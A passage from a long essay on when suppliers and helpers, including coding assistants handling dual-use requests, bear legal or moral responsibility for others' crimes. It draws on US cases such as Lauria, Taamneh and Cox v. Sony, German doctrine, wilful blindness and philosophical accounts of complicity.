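*Falcone*, *Direct Sales* and *Lauria* all concern conspiracy, which differs from accomplice liability in two relevant ways. A conspirator must have agreed to the crime, at least tacitly, but can be guilty even if nobody commits it. An accomplice need not have agreed to anything, but is liable only if someone commits or attempts the crime. A man who wants a burglary to succeed and secretly leaves a crowbar where the burglar will find it can be an accomplice without having spoken to the burglar.

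A supplier cleared of conspiracy may therefore still be an accomplice. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Falcone* that prosecutors had not charged the suppliers with aiding illegal distilling, so the Court did not decide whether they had. Some of them might have been guilty of aiding it under the knowledge rule that the Fourth Circuit adopted in *Backun* the same year.

The methods of proof carry over much better. In *Falcone*, Hand described a conspirator and an abettor as "in substance the same thing", and Fleming took several of his examples from cases about accomplices, including *Bainbridge*. Where the law requires an accomplice to have the purpose of promoting the crime, as section 2.06 of the Model Penal Code does, an inflated price or an absurdly large order is evidence of that purpose. Where knowledge is enough, the same facts matter mainly as evidence of what the supplier knew.

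### Platforms, gun makers and unknown customers

Lauria could name at least one customer who was breaking the law, whereas a social network or a gun manufacturer knows only that some of its very large number of customers will commit crimes. The Supreme Court has recently considered several civil claims based on this more general knowledge.

Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) summarises a lawsuit against Facebook, Google and Twitter. A member of the terrorist group ISIS had killed a man named Alassaf at the Reina nightclub in Turkey. His family sued the companies under a statute that lets victims of international terrorism claim damages from anyone who aids it by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies knew ISIS used their platforms to recruit members and raise money.

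The Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in another's wrongdoing. The family had not alleged that the companies gave ISIS any special treatment, and the link between the platforms and the nightclub attack was too remote. Hand had assumed in *Peoni* that civil liability extended further than criminal liability, but in *Taamneh* the Court drew on criminal cases, including *Rosemond*, to define a civil wrong.

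The ruling does not protect every supplier of a general service. A supplier might be liable if its goods are especially dangerous or it sells them in an especially unusual way, and the Court cited *Direct Sales* as an example. Justice Jackson called the decision "narrow in important respects" in a short separate opinion quoted by the law firm Akerman.

In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico sued American gun manufacturers for allegedly aiding illegal sales by dealers who supplied Mexican drug cartels. Mexico lost, even though the Court had "little doubt" that some such sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it.

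Justice Sotomayor later explained the reasons in her *Cox* opinion. Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale. The manufacturers sold to distributors they did not control, who sold to dealers. Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers knew, or could find out, which dealers were supplying the cartels. It also did not allege that the manufacturers treated lawbreaking dealers differently from honest ones. A plaintiff who relies on such a general accusation must show "pervasive, systemic, and culpable" assistance.

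Mexico's case differs from *Direct Sales*, even though guns are more like morphine than sugar. Direct Sales posted the tablets to Tate itself and had his orders in its files. A product's danger makes a suspicious order more revealing, but a manufacturer cannot tell from that danger which of many unseen dealers placed one.

### Cox and the 163,148 notices

An internet provider can have more precise information than a gun manufacturer. Cox Communications provides internet access to about six million American subscribers, some of whom infringed copyright by sharing music. Sony and other music companies hired a firm, MarkMonitor, which traced the sharing to particular internet connections and, over roughly two years, sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying them.

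Cox sent warnings and temporarily suspended accounts, and after thirteen notices it could cut a subscriber off. Sony pointed out that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 per cent of the infringement identified to it. A jury found Cox liable and awarded the music companies a billion dollars. The Fourth Circuit, which had set out its knowledge rule in *Backun* 84 years earlier, ordered the damages to be reassessed but agreed that continuing to serve known infringers was culpable enough for liability.

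All nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed with it in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on 25 March 2026. Justice Thomas wrote for seven of them that a provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended them to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent in only two ways.

One is to show that the provider induced the infringement by actively encouraging it through specific acts. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, traces inducement to a 1911 case about an unauthorised film of the novel *Ben Hur*. The film company argued that buyers could lawfully show the film in private, but it had advertised the film to theatre owners for public performance. In the *Grokster* case of 2005, the distributors of file-sharing software had promoted it as a tool for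 infringement. Sotomayor adds that they advertised to users of earlier infringing services, did not filter out illegal files and earned more when people used the software more. However, failing to prevent infringement is not enough by itself.

The other way is to show that the provider tailored its service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. In 1984 the Court applied this test to Sony, which film studios had sued over its Betamax video recorder. Buyers could use the recorder to copy films for sale, but they could also record a programme to watch later, so the Court held that Sony was not liable.

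Cox was not liable because it had not encouraged anyone to infringe and internet access has many lawful uses. The two tests, inducement and tailoring a service to infringement, resemble some of the circumstances in *Lauria*. A service tailored to infringement has no legitimate use, and inducement covers much of what Direct Sales did when it pressed Tate to buy more. But Thomas's opinion has no equivalent of Fleming's rule for serious crimes, so a provider's knowledge that a customer will infringe, however certain, cannot prove intent by itself.

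The decision applies only to copyright. The Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for infringement by others, and Thomas was reluctant to go beyond the forms of liability the Court had already recognised. Criminal courts don't have this reason for caution, because Congress has expressly made it a crime to aid a federal offence. The ruling may still influence other civil cases. Ochoa predicts that defendants will cite it in trademark disputes, and the Congressional Research Service, in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), expects it to make copyright suits over what users do with generative AI harder to win.

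### Sotomayor's separate opinion

Sotomayor, joined by Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought Thomas had ruled out other kinds of proof without good reason. She would have asked whether Cox had aided and abetted the infringement under ordinary civil law, where courts sometimes infer intent from knowledge. If someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot someone with it, a court may find that he intended to aid the shooting even if he did not want it to happen.

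She thought this reasoning failed against Cox because the notices identified connections, not people. After three notices about a family home, Cox might be substantially certain that someone would use the connection to infringe again, but it would not know which member of the household was responsible, or whether a neighbour had the Wi-Fi password. The problem was greater with universities, hospitals and the smaller internet providers that buy access from Cox and resell it to thousands of people.

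The two opinions would lead to different results if a provider did know. Sotomayor imagines a customer who walks into a shop and says he needs a new connection because a more scrupulous provider cut him off after years of piracy. She objects that under Thomas's rule the provider could sell him one with no risk of liability. Under her own approach, what the customer said would be important evidence because it concerns a particular person and what he is likely to do next.

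She also argues that the majority has removed the incentive Congress gave internet providers to act against infringers. A 1998 statute protects providers from some copyright claims if they have a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers. A provider that faces almost no claims has little need for that protection. Thomas answers that the statute creates only defences, and failing to qualify for a defence does not make anyone liable.

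### The German rule on everyday conduct

German criminal law starts from a broader idea of intent. A helper can be guilty if he recognises a real possibility that he is assisting a crime and accepts it, though his sentence is lighter than the main offender's. Without limits, this rule could criminalise many shopkeepers who serve a customer despite having doubts about him. German courts and scholars, including Claus Roxin, have therefore developed a doctrine of neutral or everyday conduct, which treats ordinary business differently depending on what the helper knew.

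In a 2000 decision about bank staff who helped customers move money abroad anonymously to evade tax, Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the rule that help counts as aiding if the main offender's conduct is aimed solely at committing a crime and the helper knows this. However routine the task, it then loses its everyday character because the helper has sided with the offender. The court did not give professionals a general exemption, since almost any act can be part of a crime.

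A helper who only thinks it possible that the other person will commit a crime is usually not guilty. The exception is when he recognises a risk so high that, by helping anyway, he makes it his business to support someone evidently inclined to commit the offence. Roxin connects this rule to a principle of trust, under which people may generally rely on others not to commit deliberate crimes until there are clear signs that a particular person will.

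In Germany, a shopkeeper who sells a crowbar knowing that the customer will use it in a burglary is therefore guilty, even if he doesn't care whether the burglary succeeds. Hand would have acquitted him. A shopkeeper who merely wonders what a stranger wants a crowbar for is normally not guilty, but he may be if he sells one after the stranger asks which bar will open the jeweller's shutter across the road without waking the owner. Unlike the rule in *Lauria*, the German rule does not depend on whether the crime is a felony or a misdemeanour.

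Its hardest requirement is that the main offender's conduct be aimed "solely" at a crime. A firm may sell raw materials to a factory it knows is illegally polluting a river. The factory would need the materials even if it stopped polluting, so on Roxin's view the sale has a lawful purpose of its own and the firm is not an accomplice. The bank case shows why the help must be described precisely. Customers can have many good reasons to send money abroad, but the anonymity served to hide it from the tax office.

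### What each circumstance is taken to show

The American cases in the table differ in what the plaintiff or prosecutor had to prove. *Falcone*, *Direct Sales* and *Lauria* were criminal conspiracy cases, while *Taamneh*, *Smith & Wesson* and *Cox* were civil claims.

| Circumstance | What courts take it to show | Case |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier advises a customer on how to use the service for crime | Direct evidence of intent | *Roy*, as described in *Lauria* |
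| The supplier charges criminals an inflated price | A stake in the crime, and so intent | *Lauria* |
| The goods or service have no substantial lawful use | Intent, if the supplier knows of the illegal use; in copyright, a service tailored to infringement | *Lauria*; *Cox* |
| A buyer orders far more than he could lawfully use | Knowledge, and sometimes intent | *Direct Sales*; *Lauria* |
| Illegal buyers make up a large share of the supplier's business | Intent, if the supplier knows of the illegal use | *Lauria* |
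| The law restricts the product | Stronger inferences of knowledge and intent from large orders and hard selling | *Direct Sales* |
| The supplier promotes large sales after an official warning | Active cooperation with the buyer's illegal trade | *Direct Sales* |
| The supplier markets a product for unlawful use | Inducement, and so intent | *Grokster*, as described in *Cox* |
| The supplier knows that the customer plans a serious crime | Possibly intent, from knowledge alone | *Lauria* |
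| The supplier knows that buyers will use ordinary goods illegally, but not that they are conspiring | Not enough to make the supplier part of their conspiracy | *Falcone* |
| A platform gives wrongdoers no special treatment | Evidence against culpable participation | *Taamneh*, as described in *Cox* |
| A manufacturer knows that some unidentified dealers break the law | Not enough to show participation in their sales | *Smith & Wesson*, as described in *Cox* |
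| Notices identify a connection but not the person using it | Not enough to show intent to aid that person | Sotomayor's opinion in *Cox* |
| The helper knows that the main offender's conduct is aimed solely at a crime | Aiding, even through routine work | German Federal Court of Justice (2000) |

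## Moral arguments about helping someone who will do harm

Courts limit a supplier's liability partly because intent is hard to prove and partly because they don't want to punish too widely. Neither reason shows that the supplier behaved well, so a supplier who isn't liable may still have done wrong.

### The crowbar and the lunch

A man with several convictions for burglary walks into a hardware shop, asks for a crowbar and tells the seller which house he will break into tonight. He pays the usual price. Then he crosses the road to a café, tells the cook the same thing and orders lunch. He is telling the truth, and both believe him. Neither wants the burglary to happen or cares if it does.

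Most people would probably say that the seller should have refused, but far fewer would say the same of the cook, even though both knowingly served a burglar for ordinary pay. A good argument about suppliers should either explain this difference or give a reason to reject it. At least one court took a stricter view of providing meals. *Against Accomplice Liability* (Kaiserman, 2021) cites a 1925 Alabama case for the rule that someone who brings a bootlegger a midday meal so that he can keep working is guilty of making the liquor.

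### Knowing help and indifference

The case against selling the crowbar is that the seller would knowingly help the burglar seriously wrong the people who live in the house. Knowingly contributing to a serious wrong is itself wrong unless there is a good enough reason, and the profit on a crowbar is not one.

Capps argues in *Rethinking Accomplice Liability* that people are morally responsible only for what they do themselves, so a helper should answer for the act of helping and not for the main offender's crime. On this view, the seller should answer for handing over a tool that he knows the buyer will use against a particular household, but not for the burglary itself.

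The argument is much weaker against the cook. The burglar could have skipped lunch or eaten at home and been just as able to force a door that night. The cook also has a better reason for serving him, since the burglar needs to eat whether or not he burgles anyone.

Selling the crowbar would be wrong even if the seller were not indifferent to the household's loss. Another hardware seller might feel dreadful about the loss and sell the bar anyway because he wants the money. He may be more sympathetic, but the victims have much the same complaint against him. The cook is also exactly as indifferent as the first seller, so if indifference made an act wrong, providing the lunch would be as wrong as selling the crowbar. Indifference is still a fault in both of them, because the loss is a reason not to help, and someone who knows about it and gives it no weight is acting on a bad attitude towards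 the victims. It can also make a wrongful sale worse.

Girgis uses a similar idea to decide which helpers share the main offender's guilt. His test, described earlier, is whether the helper intends the other person to have a criminal plan. He reasons that a burglar who plans a burglary shows himself insensitive to the reasons against it, and so does anyone who wants him to stick to the plan. The test excludes helpers who expect or intend the plan to fail, such as an informer who wants a serial killer to plan one more murder so that waiting guards can catch him.

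Neither the seller nor the cook meets this test, because neither would encourage the burglar to go ahead if he considered staying at home. Girgis explains why people more readily suspect sellers of specialised goods. The fewer innocent uses a product has, the more likely the seller needs his customer to have a criminal plan. But a lack of innocent uses is only evidence of what the seller wants, and this seller is in fact indifferent.

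The test can treat two people differently even when they may be equally to blame. Suppose one man coldly sells a murderer the only weapon available to him, while another, who wants the victim dead, offers the murderer a lift he hardly needs. Only the second man is an accomplice under the test. Girgis accepts that such cases may exist and would have legislators punish knowing help as a separate crime, as American law does with material support for terrorists. That would be a reasonable charge for the weapon seller, and it implies that a supplier who is not an accomplice under the test may still have done something seriously wrong.

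In *Untying the Gordian Knot of Mens Rea Requirements for Accomplices*, Hurd and Moore (2016) object that Girgis builds his theory on a rare case, because people who want someone to plan a crime usually also want the crime to succeed.

### Freedom to carry on ordinary business

The seller might argue that people need to buy and sell without working out what every customer will do next. If it were wrong to supply wrongdoers, traders would have to work this out, so ordinary sales must be permissible even when the customer turns out to be a criminal.

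*Reckless Complicity* (Kadish, 1997) gives three reasons why the law usually requires a helper to intend the crime: this worry about trade, the idea that a helper should be as culpable as the crime requires, and an ethic of individual responsibility. Kadish thinks people exaggerate the worry about trade. He is discussing recklessness, which requires less than the hardware seller's certainty, so his reply applies even more strongly to the seller.

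Glanville Williams, an English criminal lawyer, objected that punishing reckless help could make a criminal of a taxi driver who merely suspects that his passenger is on his way to commit a crime. Kadish agrees that this would be unacceptable, but points out that mere suspicion is not recklessness. A reckless driver consciously ignores a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the passenger will commit a crime. Honest taxi drivers would have little to fear from a rule that punished this. The law already punishes people who recklessly cause harm themselves, without disrupting ordinary life. People, Kadish writes, "aren't all that unpredictable".

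The burglar has told the hardware seller his plan, so the seller doesn't have to predict anything. He can refuse this one sale and serve everyone else as before, without questioning any of them. The worry about trade is a good reason not to make shopkeepers investigate their customers, but this seller learned of the plan without investigating.

Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, gives a better account of how far the duty extends. He thinks other people's wrongs should matter to us as much as our own, but we are usually better placed to prevent our own, so it would be inefficient to watch everyone else's as closely. Stepping in to stop a wrong also tends to take more effort and achieve less than refusing to make it possible. On this view, the seller need not stand guard outside the house all night, but he can easily put the crowbar back on the shelf. He and the cook may also both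 have a duty to phone the household. A customer at the next table who overheard the plan would have the same duty, so it does not come from supplying anything.

The worry about trade is more persuasive in the cook's case. If she must refuse to serve the burglar lunch, a barber should presumably refuse to cut his hair and a bus driver should refuse him a ride. Everyone who knew of his plan would have to deny him ordinary services, and most of these refusals would not make the burglary any less likely.

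Hurd and Moore would protect suppliers more directly. They would first require a helper to have the same state of mind that the crime requires of the person who commits it. Where recklessness is enough for criminal damage, a seller who knows that his bar will wreck a door would meet this requirement. For theft, the helper would himself have to intend that the owner lose the property for good. Because this approach would make too many people liable, they would add a "shopkeeper's privilege", a defence that does not depend on what the helper knew or wanted.

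The proposal has the merit of candour, because a court could say that a seller who knew all about the burglary had a guilty mind but was entitled to sell, rather than pretend that his mind was innocent. But that entitlement is hard to explain. Hurd and Moore suppose that each of us is morally required to look after our own conduct, and that other people's failings should not reduce our liberties. They admit that this idea is "pretty inchoate and sketchy". It also seems to assume that the sale is not wrong. If it is wrong to sell a crowbar to a man who has just announced a burglary, a seller who does so has failed to look after his own conduct.

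They also cite George Fletcher's suggestion that a supplier who fails to change his regular practice of selling is like someone who merely fails to act. Kadish rejects a similar argument about a father who gives his car keys to a reckless son, because the father has provided the means for dangerous driving, not merely failed to prevent it. The hardware seller likewise provides the means, even if he regularly sells crowbars.

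### The burglar's own choice

A bolder defence would clear the seller even if refusing were easy. On this view, a person is responsible for what he freely does, and others share that responsibility only if they intend to help. The burglar freely chooses to break into the house and the seller does not intend to help him, so the burglar alone is responsible for the burglary.

Kadish thinks certain beliefs, more than any worry about trade, explain why the law insists on intention. One is the moral belief that the wrongs other people might commit should not restrict what a person may lawfully do. Another is the view that "human actions cause, they are not caused". On this view, frost can be a link in a causal chain that starts with a careless driver, but a free choice starts a new chain.

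He tests the second belief with two fatal road accidents. In the first, a man drives over a mountain in winter with bald tyres and bad brakes, skids and kills somebody. The accident also required a sudden rainstorm, a drop in temperature that froze the road and a hitchhiker standing on the verge, but nobody thinks the driver is less to blame because of that. In the second, a father gives his car keys to a son who has barely learned to drive and is known for taking wild risks. The son kills someone, and most people blame the father less than the son. The chance that the son might have driven carefully can't be the only reason, since the first death also depended on chance. People seem to blame the father less because another person's decision led to the harm.

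Kadish does not find this distinction convincing "on a rational level" and suspects it is a product of evolution. In principle, he would hold a reckless helper liable where recklessness is enough to convict the main offender, as it is for manslaughter. Burglary requires intent, so someone who recklessly helped a burglar could be guilty only of some separate offence. He does not recommend creating such an offence, because he thinks America already uses the criminal law far too much.

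Kadish may be too quick to dismiss the distinction between human choices and natural events. We blame burglars but not frost because burglars can recognise reasons against what they do and choose to ignore them. Anyone who treated the burglar's decision as just another event would find it hard to explain why the burglar is more to blame than the seller. Kadish himself warns that the law loses public acceptance if it strays too far from perceptions this deep.

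But a person can accept all this and still blame the seller. Kaiserman distinguishes between causing a harm and contributing to it. If I threaten to kill a man unless he injures a stranger, I cause the injury because I leave him no reasonable alternative. If I give him a knife and he freely decides to injure the stranger with it, I only contribute to the injury. He is the chief wrongdoer because he chose freely, but I am still partly to blame.

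The burglar's free choice cannot explain the difference between selling him a crowbar and selling him lunch either, because he chooses just as freely after buying each. If his free choice excused the seller, the same defence would also excuse a man who doesn't care what happens and sells a loaded gun to a customer who has just named his victim.

### Another shop would have sold it

The seller may also argue that the sale can't have been wrong because it made no difference to whether the burglary happened. If he had refused, the burglar would have bought the same crowbar from the shop next door.

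A shopkeeper who says a burglar would just buy from another shop is often guessing, and he has an interest in being right. The other shop might be shut. The burglar might also announce his plan there and be refused again, or use the delay to reconsider.

Even if the seller is right that the burglar would have bought the tools next door, the shopkeeper there can make the same excuse about him. Neither would then do wrong by selling, although between them they might equip every burglar in town. Gardner, who begins with Solzhenitsyn's remark that a brave man may let the lie come into the world, "but not through me", argues that nobody can take part in another's wrong without contributing to it causally. Whether the seller takes part in the burglary therefore depends partly on whether help that someone else would have given still counts as a contribution.

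Kaiserman shows how an act can be a cause of a result that would have happened without it. In one example, three philosophers vote unanimously for a new head of department, and any one of them could have voted the other way without changing the result. On Kaiserman's account, an event is a cause if it belongs to a group of events that were together enough to produce the result in the circumstances, and would not have been enough without it. Any two of the votes form such a group, so each vote was a cause of the result.

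Kaiserman does think that being replaceable makes a contribution smaller. A cause's share depends on how likely the harm was, given that cause, compared with the same figure for the other causes:

share of one cause = P(harm, given that cause) ÷ the sum of P(harm, given each cause in turn)

Suppose a burglary requires a determined burglar, a crowbar and an alarm code, each independent of the others. In this invented example, the chance that the burglar is determined is 0.5, the chance that he can find a crowbar is 0.9, and the chance that he can get the code is 0.2. Once a seller has supplied the crowbar, the chance of a burglary is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. If he instead starts with only the code, it is 0.45, and if he starts with only the determination, it is 0.18. These three chances add up to 0.73, so the crowbar's share is 0.10 divided by 0.73, about 14 per cent, and the code's is about 62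 per cent. If crowbars were scarce and the code easy to get, the two shares would be reversed.

The lunch might have had no share in causing the burglary. It was a cause only if some group of events was enough to produce the burglary with the lunch but not without it. If the burglar would have committed the burglary just as well without eating, there is no such group. The bootlegger's meal is a closer case, because it allowed him to keep working.

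Kaiserman would abolish accomplice liability and replace it with new crimes of contributing to a harm, with longer sentences for larger contributions. A man who knowingly sold a gun to a murderer would be guilty of contributing to a death rather than of murder, which he didn't commit. Many people might welcome the change. Kaiserman cites a 2010 report by Mitchell and Roberts on public attitudes in England, in which nearly 80 per cent of people thought murder charges inappropriate for those who help or encourage a killer.

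Many legal theorists object that one cause can't be more of a cause than another. Richard Wright calls the idea "conceptually meaningless". Kaiserman replies that it makes no sense to say one co-author of a novel authored it more than the other, but one may well have contributed more to it. That is a fair reply, but a more serious difficulty is that the share can depend on facts the seller neither controls nor knows. In the invented example, the man sells the same bar with the same knowledge, yet his share rises from 14 to 62 per cent because of what other people have in stock. The share may be a reasonable measure of what he contributed, but it is a poor measure of how badly he behaved. Kaiserman treats the share as only one part of responsibility, along with how freely and how culpably the person acted.

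### What makes some help worse than other help

Some knowing help is too slight to worry about. Kadish imagines people who show an arsonist how to fasten his seat belt, tell a criminal where to wait for a taxi, or clean a glass for a drunken guest who will drive home, all knowing what the person will do. He would exclude these helpers from liability by requiring that help be substantial, which theirs is not because the wrongdoer could easily have got it elsewhere. He suggests that legislators could also require purpose, not just knowledge, for minor crimes, much as *Lauria* did.

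A crime can be serious because of the harm it does or because of the kind of act it is. Kadish compares two shooting coaches. One holds target practice too close to a footpath, and a pupil accidentally kills a passer-by. The other chooses a reasonably safe place but knows of a substantial risk that a pupil will murder a man who often goes there, and the pupil does. If the risk of death was the same and only outcomes matter, the coaches are equally to blame. If the kind of act they made possible also matters, the second coach did something worse. Many burglary victims would probably agree that the kind of act matters, since they would rather lose a window to a storm than to an intruder.

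Girgis agrees that helpers seem more blameworthy when the crime is more serious or the help more extensive. But he denies that either fact can make someone an accomplice. He compares this to a man acting alone, who commits his petty crimes just as fully as his serious ones. Both claims can be true, because the seriousness of the crime and the extent of the help can determine how wrong it was to help, even if they don't determine whether the helper shares the criminal's guilt.

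It also matters how closely the help is tied to the harm, which is different from how much the help contributes to it. Suppose the burglar is diabetic and will faint before nightfall unless he eats, and he has a spade at home that would force the door almost as well as a crowbar. The lunch now contributes more to the burglary than the crowbar does, yet it is still much easier to defend, because he would need to eat even if he weren't planning a burglary, whereas he wants the crowbar only for the break-in. A seller who refuses to sell him the crowbar deprives him of nothing he has a right to. If the cook packed him a supper so that he could watch the house without leaving his car, her help would also be tied to the burglary and would be harder to excuse.

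Even helping someone with an ordinary need can be wrong if the crime he plans is serious enough. Suppose a diabetic who needs lunch is on his way to kill someone. The cook should withhold the meal and call the police and an ambulance.

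## Suspicion, wilful blindness and the duty to ask

The seller in the hardware shop knew what the crowbar was for because the burglar announced his plan. People who send an assistant a dual-use request rarely announce theirs. The assistant may have reason for doubt, such as the unrelated customer addresses in repository B, but no proof either way. Human helpers are often just as unsure, and some prefer not to find out because they expect the law to treat suspicion more leniently than knowledge.

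### The copied deep fryer

Wilful blindness means strongly suspecting a fact and deliberately avoiding confirming it. The U.S. Supreme Court's leading definition comes from a patent dispute, *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). SEB had patented a deep fryer whose outside stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought one, copied everything except its cosmetic features and sold the copies to SEB's American competitor Sunbeam. The Court held that Pentalpha was liable for inducing Sunbeam's infringement only if it knew that Sunbeam's sales infringed a patent.

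SEB had no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the patent before April 1998, when Sunbeam told it that SEB had sued. But Pentalpha seemed to have taken care not to know. It had copied an SEB fryer made for a foreign market, and its chief executive, John Sham, knew that such products usually carry no US patent markings. It then hired an attorney to check whether it was free to sell its fryer, without telling him that the fryer was a copy. The attorney failed to find the patent and gave a favourable opinion.

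Justice Alito wrote for the majority that a wilfully blind person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. A reckless person merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk. The lower court was therefore wrong to accept "deliberate indifference" to a known risk as enough. SEB still won, because Alito could see no motive for withholding information from the attorney except to make a later denial plausible.

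Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge. He also questioned the traditional view that the two are equally blameworthy. He thought it far from obvious that a defence lawyer who avoids learning whether his client is lying about a shooting is as blameworthy as one who knowingly presents the lie. The answer may depend on why the person chose not to know. Although the case was civil, the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* notes that the Court's standard could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

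### The landlord who did not drive past

Nicholas Janis, a gambler, owned a small house near Chicago. A bookmaker he knew rented it, supposedly for a friend who had just divorced, and an illegal gambling organisation used it to take bets by telephone. An aide to the organisation's leader often paid the rent. At trial, the judge gave an "ostrich instruction", telling jurors they could infer knowledge if Janis had a strong suspicion and shut his eyes for fear of what he would learn. The jury convicted him of conducting the gambling business or aiding it.

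The house stood a short way down a side street from the road Janis took to work. Prosecutors argued that he could easily have driven past to see what was going on. Posner (1990), in *United States v. Giovanetti*, wrote that this showed only a lack of curiosity. He said it would have been different if the house had stood on the main road and Janis had changed his route to avoid seeing it. The appeals court decided that the trial judge should not have given the instruction and that Janis was entitled to a new trial.

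The distinction rests partly on what each kind of behaviour reveals. Fear of seeing something is a good explanation for a landlord's daily detour, but a landlord who never turns down a side street may simply be busy or trust his tenant. The distinction is also a matter of fairness. Posner stressed that a helper must know he is assisting an illegal activity. If failing to investigate were enough, juries could convict people merely for being less alert than a reasonable person.

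The line is less clear than the example of the two routes to work suggests. Posner accepted that avoidance can be purely mental, "a cutting off of one's normal curiosity by an effort of will". His example was a man who must have believed that some Scotch was stolen but refused to find out for sure. A footnote in *Global-Tech* cites an appeals court that also treats people as wilfully blind if they have notice that crime is particularly likely and intentionally fail to investigate. A jury will struggle to tell such a decision from ordinary lack of interest. Posner's own court still required evidence of active avoidance in 2015, when it found the instruction wrong in the case of a man accused of working for a drug cartel (Chicago Daily Law Bulletin, 2015).

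Posner also thought that a detour would help prove purpose, because a landlord who takes such trouble must badly want the gambling to succeed. That is doubtful, since the landlord might care only about collecting his rent and staying out of court.

A programmer who receives repository B and never opens the customer list resembles Janis. If she asks the user to delete the list before sending her the folder because she is afraid of what it would show, she is acting to avoid finding out, which is like changing her route to work.

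### When a high probability is enough

Under the Model Penal Code, awareness of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes otherwise. Alito described this as an attempt to incorporate wilful blindness, but the Code's rule does not require avoidance. The programmer who thinks a scope document is very probably forged, but has read every page and avoided nothing, is not wilfully blind under *Global-Tech*, even though the Code treats her as knowing of the forgery.

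The exception protects someone who sees the warning signs and still sincerely believes the document is genuine. She may be foolish, but she does not know that it is forged. Kennedy complained that the majority's definition in *Global-Tech* could cover such a person, since someone can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it is false.

The rule gives no figure for a high probability, and it doesn't extend to what a user will do with a script next week.

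### Offences for helpers who are not certain

Some legislatures have created separate offences for helpers whom the ordinary law of accomplices might miss. The New York State Senate's *Criminal facilitation in the fourth degree* makes a person guilty if he gives someone the means or opportunity for a crime, "believing it probable" that the other person intends to commit one, and the help in fact assists a felony. The helper doesn't have to want the crime or be sure of it. This offence is a misdemeanour, but the New York State Senate's *Criminal facilitation in the second degree* raises it to a felony if the helper believes it probable that he is aiding a class A felony, the most serious class, and does aid one.

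The programmer who knew about the stolen passwords and didn't care would probably be guilty of the lesser offence, provided that the break-in was a felony and her script helped. A programmer who thought a crime was possible but unlikely would not be guilty of it. The statute doesn't require her to find out more, because guilt depends on what she believes.

The UK's *Serious Crime Act 2007* creates three offences of encouraging or assisting crime in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Section 44 covers someone who does an act capable of helping a crime and intends it to help. Foreseeing that it will help is not enough by itself, so this section is no easier to satisfy than the English accomplice rule. Section 45 requires only that the helper believe the crime will be committed and that his act will assist it. Section 46 covers a helper who believes that at least one of several crimes will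 follow but has no belief about which, such as a man who supplies stolen passwords for use in either fraud or blackmail. A helper can be guilty of any of the three offences even if nobody commits the crime, and one convicted under section 44 or 45 can receive any sentence available for that crime.

Suspecting that somebody might commit a crime does not amount to believing that he will. But under the Act, it is enough to believe that the crime will happen if certain conditions are met, for example if a former employer refuses to pay the user what he demands. Under section 47, the helper must believe that the other person will do the act, but need only be reckless about the circumstances that make it criminal and about whether that person will have the state of mind the crime requires.

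Suppose the programmer is certain that the user will run her script against a website tonight. She realises that the owner may not have agreed and that the user may know this, and she takes the risk without good reason. On the wording of the Act, that could be enough to make her liable, whereas to be an accomplice in England she would have to know that the owner had not agreed. In security work, any doubt is usually about whether the user has permission to run the tool he asks for, not whether he will run it, and section 47 requires only recklessness about permission.

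### The defence of acting reasonably

Honest suppliers take some risks too, and section 50 gives them a defence. It protects a helper who proves that he acted reasonably in circumstances he knew about. It also protects a helper who was mistaken about the circumstances, if he proves that both his belief and his decision to act on it were reasonable. The helper has the burden of proof, so a jury that can't decide whether he acted reasonably should reject the defence.

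The *Serious Crime Act 2007* lists three factors to consider: how serious the expected offence was, and any purpose or authority the helper claims to have been acting under. Its explanatory notes add that the list is not exhaustive. Seriousness affects how much care is reasonable. A quick glance at a scope document might be enough for a tool that checks whether a page loads, but not for one that could open a hospital's patient records.

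The purpose and authority in this list are the helper's own. The programmer might claim that she was writing the script for a security firm's test and on its instructions. What the user told her matters instead as a reason for believing that the website's owner had agreed. A jury may find that belief unreasonable if she merely took his word for it. She would have much stronger evidence that it was reasonable if she had read the scope document and found the website on it. The section therefore gives a helper with doubts a practical reason to ask questions, though it does not require her to.

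### What an assistant can do with a suspicion

Courts are deciding whom to punish, so they distinguish between failing to look and refusing to look. Developers can hold a coding assistant to a higher standard than Janis because no one goes to prison if it falls short. When the assistant has a real reason for doubt and permission to read a file that would help resolve it, leaving the file unopened is hard to defend, since opening it often takes only a moment.

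With the password request, the assistant could proceed, look at the available evidence, ask the user, help in part or refuse. Proceeding makes sense when the suspicion is slight and the possible harm small, as with many requests to scan a user's own code for common flaws. If the doubt is more serious, it is usually best to look at the evidence first. Reading a scope document takes little of an honest user's time and may spare him a question.

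Asking is useful for facts that are not in the folder, such as who owns the target. If doubt remains, partial help can reduce the harm. The assistant could write a script that works only against the staging server and stops after a few attempts, or explain how to protect the login page against password guessing. The script's restrictions offer less protection than they seem to, because anyone who can read the script can probably remove them. Partial help works best when the user would find it hard to supply what the assistant left out.

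Refusal is appropriate when the possible harm is grave and neither the files nor the user's answer to a question could reduce the doubt enough. An assistant that refuses before checking the files will turn away some users whose permission is documented there.

### Good faith in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* listed "Assume best intentions from the user or developer" and "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among its default behaviours. Defaults had to be consistent with firmer rules, including one about complying with the law, so those rules could limit the assumption of good faith.

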